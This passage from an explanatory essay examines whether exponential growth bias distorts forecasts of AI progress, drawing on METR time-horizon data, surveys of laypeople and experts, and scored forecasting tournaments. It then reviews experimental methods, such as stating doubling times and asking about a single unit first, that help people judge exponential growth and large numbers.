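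This answers part of the criticism in *Against the METR graph*, where Witkin objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. Such a bias would distort the trend only if it differed between short and long tasks, which could have happened if more skilled people timed the harder ones. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

Witkin also objects that the tasks are unrealistic, so the trend may not extend to other kinds of work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where answers are equally easy to check. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test, though there were too few early results for much confidence. METR's November update included work that requires judgement.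 AI models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR reports exponential trends in several other fields but expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude.

### Inputs, ability and effects

A forecaster can also go wrong by confusing the inputs to AI, such as computing power and spending, with what the models can do or with AI's effects. Inputs can grow exponentially while ability grows slowly, and ability can grow while the effects on the economy are small.

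Growth in inputs matters to the dispute because it may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that progress will slow once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing power. A company that raises that share from 1 to 50 per cent multiplies the computing power for this training by 50 without buying any more. After that, the share can at most double, and further growth requires more computing power in total. But progress can also come from better techniques. Bengio and colleagues write that these, rather than larger training runs, produced most of the gains of 2025.

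The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that a METR investigation of Anthropic found that scores on the company's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A straight line on this index corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but that the unreleased models show a lasting acceleration.

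METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and attributes most of it to researchers' use of AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at Anthropic's rival OpenAI, cites sceptics who reply that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' abilities. Both can be right, because besides training models, a company uses computing power for experiments and for running the AI agents that help its staff. Outsiders can't easily decide between the explanations, because Anthropic had METR redact much of the evidence.

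AI's ability on tests also differs from its ability at work. Naam estimates from company data that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real research tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths, or horizons, he infers from the Epoch index for the same success rate are 33 and 41 times as long. He expected some gap, because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. He also argues that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies.

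OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives a more encouraging picture of the same work at lower success rates. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. October's agents therefore did better on the longer tasks than March's agents did on tasks half as long. If the two sets of tasks are comparable, the horizon at a success rate of around a quarter more than doubled in seven months. Progress on real work may therefore also be exponential, from a much lower starting point.

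The effects of greater ability can be smaller still. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, yet the company's index rose only about twice as fast as before. The 12 comes from informal polls and interviews and may be too high. But both figures could be right, because the parts of a job that AI doesn't speed up soon take most of the time. If people do half of a project 12 times as fast and the other half at the old speed, they finish it in 54 per cent of the original time, or about 1.8 times as fast. Bengio and colleagues point out that the effects outside the AI companies are delayed further because people need time to fit AI into their work.

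## How well people have forecast AI progress

If exponential growth bias distorts forecasts about AI, they should be too low, with the largest errors for fast-growing quantities and distant dates. Low forecasts alone are weak evidence of the bias, because old information or an unexpected discovery can also make a forecast too low. Some well-known forecasts were much too high.

### What laypeople believed in 2017

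Besides the bank-deposit experiment, Meikle ran five studies of beliefs about AI. In September 2017, he asked 213 Americans when computers or robots would be able to do each of twelve tasks, or when they had first done it if they already could. By his account, machines had already done four of the twelve.

| Task | Year machines did it | Median answer | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human at matching images | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
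| Identify types of cancer | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional poker player | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |

The median date for every task was in the future. Meikle attributes this to exponential growth bias, but the participants weren't extending a trend. Someone who had missed the news of that year's poker tournament could have answered 2020 without any view about growth. The date for identifying cancer is also doubtful, because Meikle's main example, IBM's Watson, reportedly chose the same treatments as doctors in 99 per cent of cases, which is a different task. On the other three tasks, the median answer was only three to five years late.

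A second study contradicted Meikle's prediction that laypeople would give later dates for advances in AI than experts did. He asked each of 388 other Americans about one of two events. One was the arrival of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The other was a computer passing an hour-long Turing test, in which a person exchanging typed messages with it cannot tell that it is a computer. Participants gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of the event, and Meikle compared their answers with earlier surveys of AI experts.

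Laypeople's median date for a 50 per cent chance of human-level intelligence was 2040, against 2045 for the experts. For a 90 per cent chance, it was 2055, against 2075. Laypeople's dates for the Turing test were ten years earlier than the experts' at 50 per cent and 25 years earlier at 90 per cent. The experts had answered several years before, so expert opinion may have changed by 2017, and only 21 of them had judged the Turing test. Agreeing with experts also does not make a forecast accurate. Still, the study does not support the idea that laypeople expect slower progress than experts.

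The two results are hard to reconcile. One group expected AI to identify cancers in thirteen years, while another gave even odds that machines would match people in most professions by 2040. The question format may explain part of the difference, because the first study offered "never" as an answer and the second asked for three dates.

Meikle also asked 100 people when self-driving cars would cover 90 per cent of the miles driven in the United States, and their median answer was 2055. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook and described himself as more pessimistic than most experts, guessed 2025 or 2030. Meikle meant the contrast to show that progress would surprise laypeople. But 2025 has passed and people still drive nearly all the miles, so the laypeople may turn out to be closer than Russell.

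### Accepting a growth rate and rejecting its result

Meikle suspected a second cause, motivated reasoning, which is the tendency to reach the conclusions one wants to be true. People might accept that AI is improving fast and still reject what that implies. To test this, he had 802 Americans choose their own premises. They first said whether humans or computers were more intelligent, and whether by a factor of a hundred, a thousand or a million. Then they chose whether computers become 1, 25, 50, 100 or 250 per cent more intelligent each year.

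The survey then showed participants what their answers implied after 50 years. Someone who put humans a thousand times ahead and chose 50 per cent annual growth was told that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans, since 1.5⁵⁰ / 1,000 is roughly 638,000. Participants rated their agreement with the result from 1 to 7. Some participants saw "chimpanzee" in place of "human" throughout. The compounding worked the same way for both groups, so lower agreement about humans would suggest that people resist the idea of being overtaken.

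Average agreement was 4.29 with the result about humans and 4.54 with the result about chimpanzees. Among the 318 people who chose growth of 50 per cent or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89. Both differences are statistically significant, but all four averages are above the scale's midpoint of 4, so on average people leaned slightly towards accepting even the result about humans.

The gap may also have causes other than motive, since it may be easier to believe that computers will overtake chimpanzees. The larger gap is harder to interpret, because people chose their growth rates after reading about one species or the other, so the two subgroups may differ in other ways. Someone can also choose 50 per cent as today's rate and, without contradiction, doubt that it will last for 50 years.

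In another study, 639 people rated their agreement with statements such as the claim that by 2060 machines will be able to do most of the tasks that humans do today. Average agreement was 4.16 when the statements stood alone, 4.15 when they ended with a benefit such as more freedom, and 3.66 when they ended with a harm such as mass unemployment. The drop could reflect motivated reasoning, in which people doubt a forecast because they dislike the outcome. It could also reflect an economic opinion, since some people may expect very capable machines but think that new jobs will appear.

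The last study tried to connect the two biases. Meikle told 909 people that computers would soon either help or replace humans in 50,000 American jobs, and that this number would then grow by 50,000, by 10 per cent or by 50 per cent a year. He asked whether computers would reach essentially all jobs by 4516, 2101 or 2055 respectively. People agreed more when computers helped workers (4.09) than when they replaced them (3.48), and more under the slowest growth (3.99) than under the fastest (3.63).

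The second difference looks like exponential growth bias, but the slowest growth was given 2,500 years, and anyone who doubted the premises would find such a distant date safer. The date given for the fastest growth, 2055, was also wrong. At 50 per cent a year, 50,000 jobs would pass the total of 125 million in 2038, seventeen years earlier. Meikle had predicted that unwelcome consequences would make exponential growth bias worse, but found no significant evidence of this (*p* = 0.28).

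*Unaware and Unaccepting* (Meikle and Bonner, 2024) reports two experiments on the same questions. According to the University of Kansas article *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, several hundred Americans took part, and people rejected unwelcome results even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. The article quotes Meikle as saying that a penny doubled 64 times comes to more than 184 billion dollars, and it doesn't correct the error. The total is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much.

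### Forecasts that proved too slow

Forecasts with a closing date are a fairer test because they can be compared with what happened. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Forecasters predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be at the end of June in each of the next four years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first-year forecasts with the results.

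| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to mislead) | 70.4% | somewhat lower than forecast |

The first two results lay far outside the range that forecasters thought likely. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter, but this explains only part of the error. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Its forecasters faced no such limit, yet they gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would pass 50 per cent by 2026.

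The forecast of 12.7 per cent for MATH was far too low, but exponential growth bias explains the error poorly. The best score was 6.9 per cent when the contest opened, so even someone who expected it to double every year would have predicted only about 14 per cent. One system, Minerva, then raised the record from 7 to 50 per cent, and its result came out on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the forecast would have been too high.

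The forecasters' main mistake was being too sure that scores would not jump. A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that the best score on Lambada, an earlier benchmark, had risen from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year. Anyone who had looked for such precedents would have allowed for a wider range of results.

Forecasts for the following year were better. Steinhardt registered his own in July 2022 and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH score reached 69.6 per cent, slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU score was slightly above his median for that benchmark. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well, while Hypermind's forecasts were again far too low on MMLU. So much improvement after one round of feedback suggests that a fixed inability to grasp fast growth did not cause the first year's errors, although two benchmarks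 are a small sample.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held a larger tournament between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts and "superforecasters", people who have made unusually accurate predictions on many subjects. According to Steinhardt, the superforecasters at first gave only a 5 per cent chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55 per cent in 2024. The best score passed that level by mid-2023. The superforecasters had overlooked Minerva, so their starting point was out of date.

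The Forecasting Research Institute has since been able to score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that these also cover subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38, according to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The superforecasters' general forecasting skill does not seem to have kept them from missing a recent result in AI.

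A newer panel has also underestimated the pace of progress. In 2026 the institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest task time horizon, at 80 per cent success, that any model would have at the end of the year. On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, and the published results nearly reached the panel's median forecast. Even linear growth from then on would have passed the median well before December, so mistaking exponential growth for linear growth can't be the whole explanation. Panellists who answered before 8 May may have started from an older and lower figure.

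Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the actual results with the median forecasts of 421 people surveyed by the AI Digest newsletter. These respondents were more optimistic about AI progress than most. Some of the table's starting values rose soon after the survey opened, when OpenAI announced its o3 model.

| Quantity | Starting value | Forecast for 2025 | Result |
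|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

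Revenue is the item most like a laboratory problem, because it has no ceiling at 100 per cent and had been multiplying. Yet the people who explained their forecasts often did multiply, by two or three. The survey had also given them an out-of-date starting figure; the true revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Tripling even that gives $19.2 billion, which is too low because revenue grew 4.8-fold. These forecasters had underestimated the growth rate, which is a different mistake from compounding a known rate badly.

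### Forecasts that proved too fast

Some of the field's founders expected AI to progress much faster than it did. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Neither man assumed that progress would be slow and steady.

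In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and then improve very rapidly. The group later compared the scenario with events and estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. At that pace, something the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three years, and a quantity expected to double every four months would double about every six, which is still very fast.

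How accurate a forecast looks depends on how one measures progress. A reader's comment on the group's blog cites a METR finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. When maintainers judged the work, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon fell from about 50 minutes to 8.

According to FutureSearch, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, moved their dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) later during 2025, then earlier again in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. AGI here means AI that can do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Their group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier still. If they had consistently underestimated growth, they would have had to keep moving their dates earlier.

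On Metaculus, the crowd's median date for the first "weakly general" AI moved later between 2025 and 2026, and stood at August 2028 in July 2026. Forecasters may have moved the date without thinking that AI had slowed, because the question requires a single system to pass several specific tests, including learning an old Atari game, and companies have little reason to build a system for that purpose.

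People also overestimate how much AI helps them now. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, asked 401 Americans to predict how long 24 short tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists, would take. Another 836 did the tasks, either alone or with OpenAI's GPT-4o. People expected AI to save about 69 seconds per task. Overall it saved no significant amount of time, although it saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks.

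People's predictions of how long tasks would take without AI were accurate on average, but tasks with AI took 58 seconds longer than they expected. GPT-4o replied in about three seconds, and people spent the rest of the time writing requests and reading answers. On one logic problem, people expected AI to save more than two minutes, but those who used it took almost two minutes longer than those who worked alone. Participants found the tasks less tiring with AI, so they may have mistaken less effort for less time.

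Experience may not correct the mistake. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people who had just done a task with AI used it more often afterwards and believed more strongly that it was faster. Both studies are evidence against the idea that people underestimate AI in every respect, though neither is about future progress.

### Forecasts of economic growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the American public. The median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of about 2.5 per cent a year. Government and private-sector forecasts are typically 2.0 per cent for the medium term and 1.7 per cent for the long term. People who expect AI to transform the economy may see a forecast of ordinary growth as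 a failure to understand exponentials.

Karger and colleagues also described a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. If that happened, experts expected annual economic growth of around 4 per cent and a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall. Over 25 years, annual growth of 2.5 per cent makes an economy 1.9 times as large, and 4 per cent makes it 2.7 times as large.

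Exponential growth bias probably doesn't explain these answers. Participants named a yearly rate, so they didn't have to compound anything. Someone with the bias might underestimate how much richer a country becomes by growing at 4 per cent a year, but that gives them no reason to forecast 2.5 per cent instead. The reasons the economists gave were past growth rates, slow adoption, an ageing population, government responses and shortages of infrastructure.

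The experts' disagreement about the long run was mostly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, not how soon it would arrive. Economic models differ just as widely. Karger and colleagues cite one estimate that AI will add only 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a model in which productivity grows by more than 18 per cent a year once AI can do almost all jobs. The forecasts are for 2030 and 2050, so nobody yet knows which groups were too cautious.

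### Other causes of a low forecast

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) calls people's repeated underestimates of AI progress "exponential blindness". Its example is a logistic forecast by Ge and colleagues, which came out on the same day as new models from OpenAI and Anthropic that continued the exponential trend. But Ge and colleagues had calculated both the logistic and exponential curves, so they did not make the mistake of someone who thinks that doubling one nine times gives ten rather than 512.

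In many cases, caution is a more likely cause of low forecasts. Forecasters who see the current score beside a question may predict something close to it, and one participant in Steinhardt's contests suspected that Hypermind's display of current scores had this effect. Such caution would lower forecasts whether a quantity was growing exponentially, growing linearly or about to jump.

Forecasts can seem to conflict when they use different definitions and so concern different events, but this doesn't explain all of the disagreement, as three median dates for human-level or more advanced AI show. The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

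| Who answered | What AI must be able to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Meikle's participants, 2017 | Most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Respondents to the survey about 2025 | Every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2030 |
| Institute's experts, 2026 | Every mainly non-physical job better than a professional at the 90th percentile | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

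The most demanding definition has the earliest date. The people who answered that question were mainly the newsletter's readers and social media followers, who were probably more likely than most people to expect fast progress. The forecast date therefore seems to depend at least as much on who answers as on what the question means.

The same respondents' answers complicate the case for motivated reasoning. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10 per cent chance that such AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, yet half expected such AI by 2030. Fear of a development evidently does not always make people predict a later date for it. Motives can also encourage earlier forecasts, since a company raising money benefits if investors believe in rapid progress.

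Forecasts of AI's effects can be too high even when forecasts of its abilities are right, because adoption can be slow. Respondents to the survey about 2025 came close on most benchmarks but expected more public concern than there was. Revenue, however, grew much faster than they predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* suggests that recent benchmark results show the median expert substantially underestimating progress.

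The forecasting record also depends on which years are scored. Nearly all the forecasts that researchers have scored in detail concern 2022 to 2026, when AI improved unusually fast and a single advance such as Minerva could make several forecasts wrong at once. If someone had scored the predictions of the 1960s in 1985, most of the errors would probably have been overestimates of progress instead of underestimates.

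## Methods that reduce these errors

Forecasts of AI test scores improved after a year in which forecasters saw how wrong they had been. Most people who judge a growth rate or a death toll get no such feedback, or get it too late. Researchers have therefore tried asking the question differently, so that people answer more accurately the first time.

### Warnings and smaller steps

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports three online studies of Americans that Joris Lammers and two colleagues ran in March 2020, while US coronavirus cases were doubling about every three days. In the first study, participants guessed the case totals for the previous five days without help. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 46 per cent.

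In the second study, half the participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine cases rising at a steady pace, and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses curved upwards more than the other group's, though still less than the real figures. They also supported social distancing more (*p* = 0.019). But only they saw the doubling time, and that fact may have helped more than the advice about the bias.

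In the third study, participants saw the current number of cases and the doubling time, and estimated the number 15 days later. Some answered in one step. Others first estimated the number after 3, 6, 9 and 12 days, and their final estimates were 2.73 times as high as those of the one-step group. They also supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly (*p* = 0.024).

Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated this test with 124 German students. They told one group to double the number every three days and let them write down the intermediate totals. That group's estimates were 142 per cent higher on average. Its approval of limits on social contact was about 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale, but approval of closing restaurants, wearing masks and teaching partly online did not differ significantly. The one significant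 result (*p* = 0.037) is weak evidence, because a common correction for testing four measures would require a *p*-value below 0.0125.

Jäckle and Ettensperger also suspect that 10 to 15 per cent of the participants in the American study answered carelessly. Random answers to a question with no upper limit tend to be too high, so they could have distorted the original results. Breaking the problem into steps clearly raises estimates, but the effect on policy opinions is smaller and less certain. Neither team measured whether participants then stayed farther from other people.

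### Doubling times and dates

The wording of the growth rate also matters. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked 459 Swiss university students about a country with 974 cases of a disease. Some read that cases grew by 26 per cent a day, and others that they doubled every three days, which is almost the same speed. In a slower version, cases grew by 9 per cent a day or doubled every eight days. Some students estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and others estimated how long it would take to reach a million. They were asked not to use calculators.

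The table shows the share of students who underestimated the growth, or the benefit of slowing it, followed by the median answer.

| Question | Correct answer | Told the daily rate | Told the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | about 1 million | 90%; 15,000 | 67%; 256,000 |
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 65%; 5,000 | 41%; 15,000 |
| Days to a million cases, fast growth | 30 | 42%; 30 | 21%; 30 |
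| Days to a million cases, slow growth | 80 | 54%; 90 | 28%; 80 |
| Cases avoided in 30 days by slowing growth | about 985,000 | 94%; 8,600 | 87%; 82,000 |
| Days gained by slowing growth | 50 | 44%; 60 | 36%; 50 |

Growth is easier to calculate from a doubling time than from a daily rate. Thirty days contain ten doublings of three days each, which multiply the cases roughly a thousandfold. Using the daily rate means raising 1.26 to the thirtieth power, which few people can do in their heads. The median answer of 256,000 corresponds to about eight doublings, so it is too low by a factor of four but only six days behind the true figure. People do better when they estimate a date partly because a small error in time becomes a large error in cases.

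The median of 30 days for fast growth could be luck, because a month is a natural guess. The medians of 80 and 50 days are harder to explain that way. The shares are harder to compare, because people guessing at random around the right answer would underestimate half the time, so a share of 41 per cent does not show a general tendency to underestimate.

Officials usually need to know what a measure would achieve, and the students found this hardest to estimate when they had to answer in cases. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021), a follow-up analysis of the same data, suggests that it helps to ask what will happen with the measure, then what will happen without it, and only then for the difference. Among students given doubling times, those first asked how many cases would be avoided gave answers equal to about 14 per cent of the gap between their own later estimates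 for fast and slow growth. Among those who estimated fast and slow growth first, the figure was 81 per cent.

Awareness of the bias did not protect the students. Of those who estimated the number of cases, 83 per cent of the group given daily rates and 91 per cent of the group given doubling times thought that other participants had guessed too low. The researchers asked about this only at the end, and the question may have suggested the idea to some students. Still, the result supports the suspicion that the American warning worked mainly by supplying a doubling time. Schonger and Sele also report that teaching people about exponential growth partly reduced the bias in some experiments and had almost no effect in others.

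The same questions apply to AI. Suppose a regulator wants a rule in place before AI systems can complete tasks ten times as long as they can now. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, or 23 months if the task time horizon doubles every seven months and 13 months if it doubles every four. The regulator would probably find "ten months less to prepare" easier to act on than a comparison of yearly growth rates. However, Schonger and Sele measured beliefs about an imaginary disease, so their results don't show that regulators would decide differently.

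### Reading growth from a graph

Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which should make it easier to extend. *Is my visualization better than yours?* tested this with 95 Lithuanian students, who saw invented Covid-19 figures for three countries on either a linear or a logarithmic graph. The table shows how many answered correctly.

| Task | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis |
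|---|---|---|
| Read the number of new cases on one day | 86% | 42% |
| Say in which of two periods cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Predict which country's path a third would follow | 60% | 96% |

Many students read the logarithmic axis as if it were linear. A point about halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 stands for roughly 300 cases, but the students often chose 500. Similarly, the point halfway between 1 hour and 16 hours on a logarithmic chart of AI time horizons is 4 hours, not 8.5.

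The students also had to predict a number of cases. They guessed too low from the linear graph and too high from the logarithmic one, so the logarithmic axis reversed the bias instead of removing it.

The Lithuanian team also reviews research that is less favourable to logarithmic axes. In one experiment, logarithmic axes made people worse at both describing the data and making predictions. Even professional ecologists read graphs more accurately when the axes were linear. If university students and scientists struggle with logarithmic axes, the general public will probably struggle too.

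The team then showed the students two slides of explanation and repeated the questions, using graphs with more labels and gridlines. On the linear graph, correct predictions of which path the third country would follow rose from 61 to 93 per cent. On the logarithmic graph, correct readings of a value rose from 35 to 89 per cent among computer science students, but only from 50 to 58 per cent among language students. No comparison group repeated the questions without the slides, so some of the gain may come from the clearer graphs or the second attempt. For a public report, it seems safest to print both kinds of graph and state the important values in words.

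### Asking about one person first

Unit asking is a method for making donations more sensitive to the number of people in need. Before naming a gift for a whole group, donors say what they would give to one member. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) tested the method with an appeal for Christmas presents for 20 children from poor families. People asked only about the group offered $47 on average, while those who first named a sum for one child offered $90 for the group.

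Larger gifts alone don't show that people paid more attention to the number of children, so another of their experiments, with 1,979 people, varied the size of the group. Half the participants named only a gift for the whole group, and the other half first named a gift for a smaller unit of either one child or five. The last column gives the scope elasticity calculated from the averages.

| Method | 20 children | 200 children | Scope elasticity |
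|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only about the group | $39 | $75 | 0.28 |
| Asked about a smaller unit first | $63 | $204 | 0.51 |

The difference between $39 and $75 was not statistically significant, but the difference between $63 and $204 was. Unit asking therefore made people more sensitive to numbers, although a proportional response would have been $630 for 200 children. The gifts were hypothetical and had no upper limit. A few very large offers raised the $204 average, so the elasticity of 0.51 is imprecise. Moche and colleagues report that the method also raised real donations in a field experiment by Christopher Hsee's team, which proposed it.

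Part of the effect of unit asking may come from anchoring, in which an earlier number pulls a later answer towards it. People who first named a sum for five children offered the whole group an average of $174, while those who first named a sum for one child offered $93. The whole group was the same size on average in both cases, so need does not explain the difference. A fundraiser could use unit asking to increase gifts without making donors better at comparing causes.

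In these experiments, photographs and personal stories of a single identified child made donors feel more distress but did not raise their gifts. In an appeal for children with cancer, people who read a letter from the parents of a girl who had died offered $56, while people who read a general description of the hospital's work offered $71.

### Judging options side by side

People are also more likely to favour the larger group when they see it next to a smaller one. The students who imagined running a medical charity mostly ranked treatments by the number of lives saved once they saw the treatments together. Moche and colleagues cite similar results for donations, where people who see appeals for one child and for eight at the same time usually prefer to help the eight.

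However, a comparison can make people more consistent by reducing the help they give to one person. Moche and colleagues describe an earlier study in which exercises in careful thinking lowered gifts to a single child without raising gifts to a group. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding statistics to one victim's story cut donations almost to the level that statistics alone produced. This is a serious drawback for a charity that depends on donations, but it matters much less to a health ministry that only has to decide where to spend a fixed budget.

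Seeing several options together can also cause an error. *Designing Resource Allocation Tools to Promote Fair Allocation* (2024) describes diversification bias, the tendency to spread resources evenly over the available choices. An official who sees two programmes on one page might split the money equally between them, even if one is far more cost-effective. To prevent this, the page should show what the next million dollars would achieve in each programme, as well as the number of people who need help.

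### Restating large figures

A large number may be easier to judge in a familiar unit. A million seconds is less than 12 days, while a billion is almost 32 years. This comparison helps people tell "million" from "billion", because most people have a sense of both lengths of time. In the study of war deaths described earlier, restating total deaths as deaths per day made people's judgements of size almost proportional to the actual numbers. This is strong evidence about perceived size, but the researchers did not ask anyone to spend money or choose a policy.

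Restating a number can also make a problem look smaller. If an AI product has 100 million users and seriously harms one in 10,000, the rate sounds negligible, but that is 10,000 people. Percentages seem to have misled the students who favoured the small refugee camp. When officials compare programmes, the number of people helped and the cost per person are safer measures than the share of a problem solved.

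Some designers try to show the total and the individuals together. *From Statistics to Individuals* (2026) explores graphics that let viewers zoom from a total to single people. It notes that stories about victims often move people more than plain numbers do, but may give little idea of how many were affected. Such a graphic could both move viewers and show the scale, but stronger feelings would not necessarily lead to better decisions.

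### When to calculate

A written calculation should replace judgement when people know the starting figures and the rule for calculating the result, and agree on what they want to achieve. These conditions hold for a loan at a fixed rate, and for a choice between two equally certain programmes that save different numbers of lives.

Forecasts rarely meet all these conditions, because the rule is uncertain. The German students read that the United States had about 50,000 coronavirus cases on 25 March 2020 and had to estimate the number on 9 April. Five more doublings would have brought the total to 1.6 million, but growth slowed, and there were fewer than half a million confirmed cases. A student who calculated correctly would have overestimated the number by a factor of more than three. One who guessed 450,000 would have been nearly right but still counted as biased.

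Schonger and Sele therefore want schools to teach people how to choose a model as well as how to calculate with it. They warn against assuming that all growth is either linear or exponential, or that exponential growth is always fast. Someone who expects exponential growth to be fast may not recognise it in its early stages.

A forecaster can avoid false precision by repeating the calculation with different assumptions. Suppose an AI system has a task time horizon of 16 hours, and the forecaster wants to estimate the horizon in two years. The table uses three doubling times that METR has published for different periods, with and without an assumed ceiling of 400 hours.

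| Doubling time | No ceiling | Ceiling of 400 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 170 hours | about 120 hours |
| 131 days | about 760 hours | about 260 hours |
| 89 days | about 4,700 hours | about 370 hours |

An analyst who reported only the figure of 4,700 hours would have calculated correctly but hidden nearly all the uncertainty. The table also shows which assumption deserves more research. Over two years, the ceiling makes little difference if the horizon doubles every seven months, but it changes the answer about thirteenfold if the horizon doubles every 89 days.

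### Language models as advisers

An official could ask a language model to do these calculations or recommend a decision. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models from four companies questions that psychologists had written to reveal human biases. Some questions tested beliefs and had a correct answer in probability or statistics, while others tested preferences. In one preference question, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between a further $500 for certain and an even chance of a further $1,000 or nothing. In another version, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. The final sums are the same in both versions, yet most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second.

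More advanced models answered questions about beliefs more accurately. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five right and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. On questions about preferences, more advanced models answered more like people. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer, which violates expected-utility theory, to four of six questions, while the older Claude 2 did so on only one. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback teaches models human preferences. Telling a model to think like a rational investor reduced its biases only modestly, and adding further useful information to that instruction did not work.

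Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and much better ones have replaced them. But the difference between beliefs and preferences probably still matters for choosing which questions to ask a model. Compounding a known growth rate has a correct answer, so a model is likely to be useful for it. How much a government should spend to protect a larger group is partly a question of values, and a model may have learned people's insensitivity to numbers along with their other preferences.

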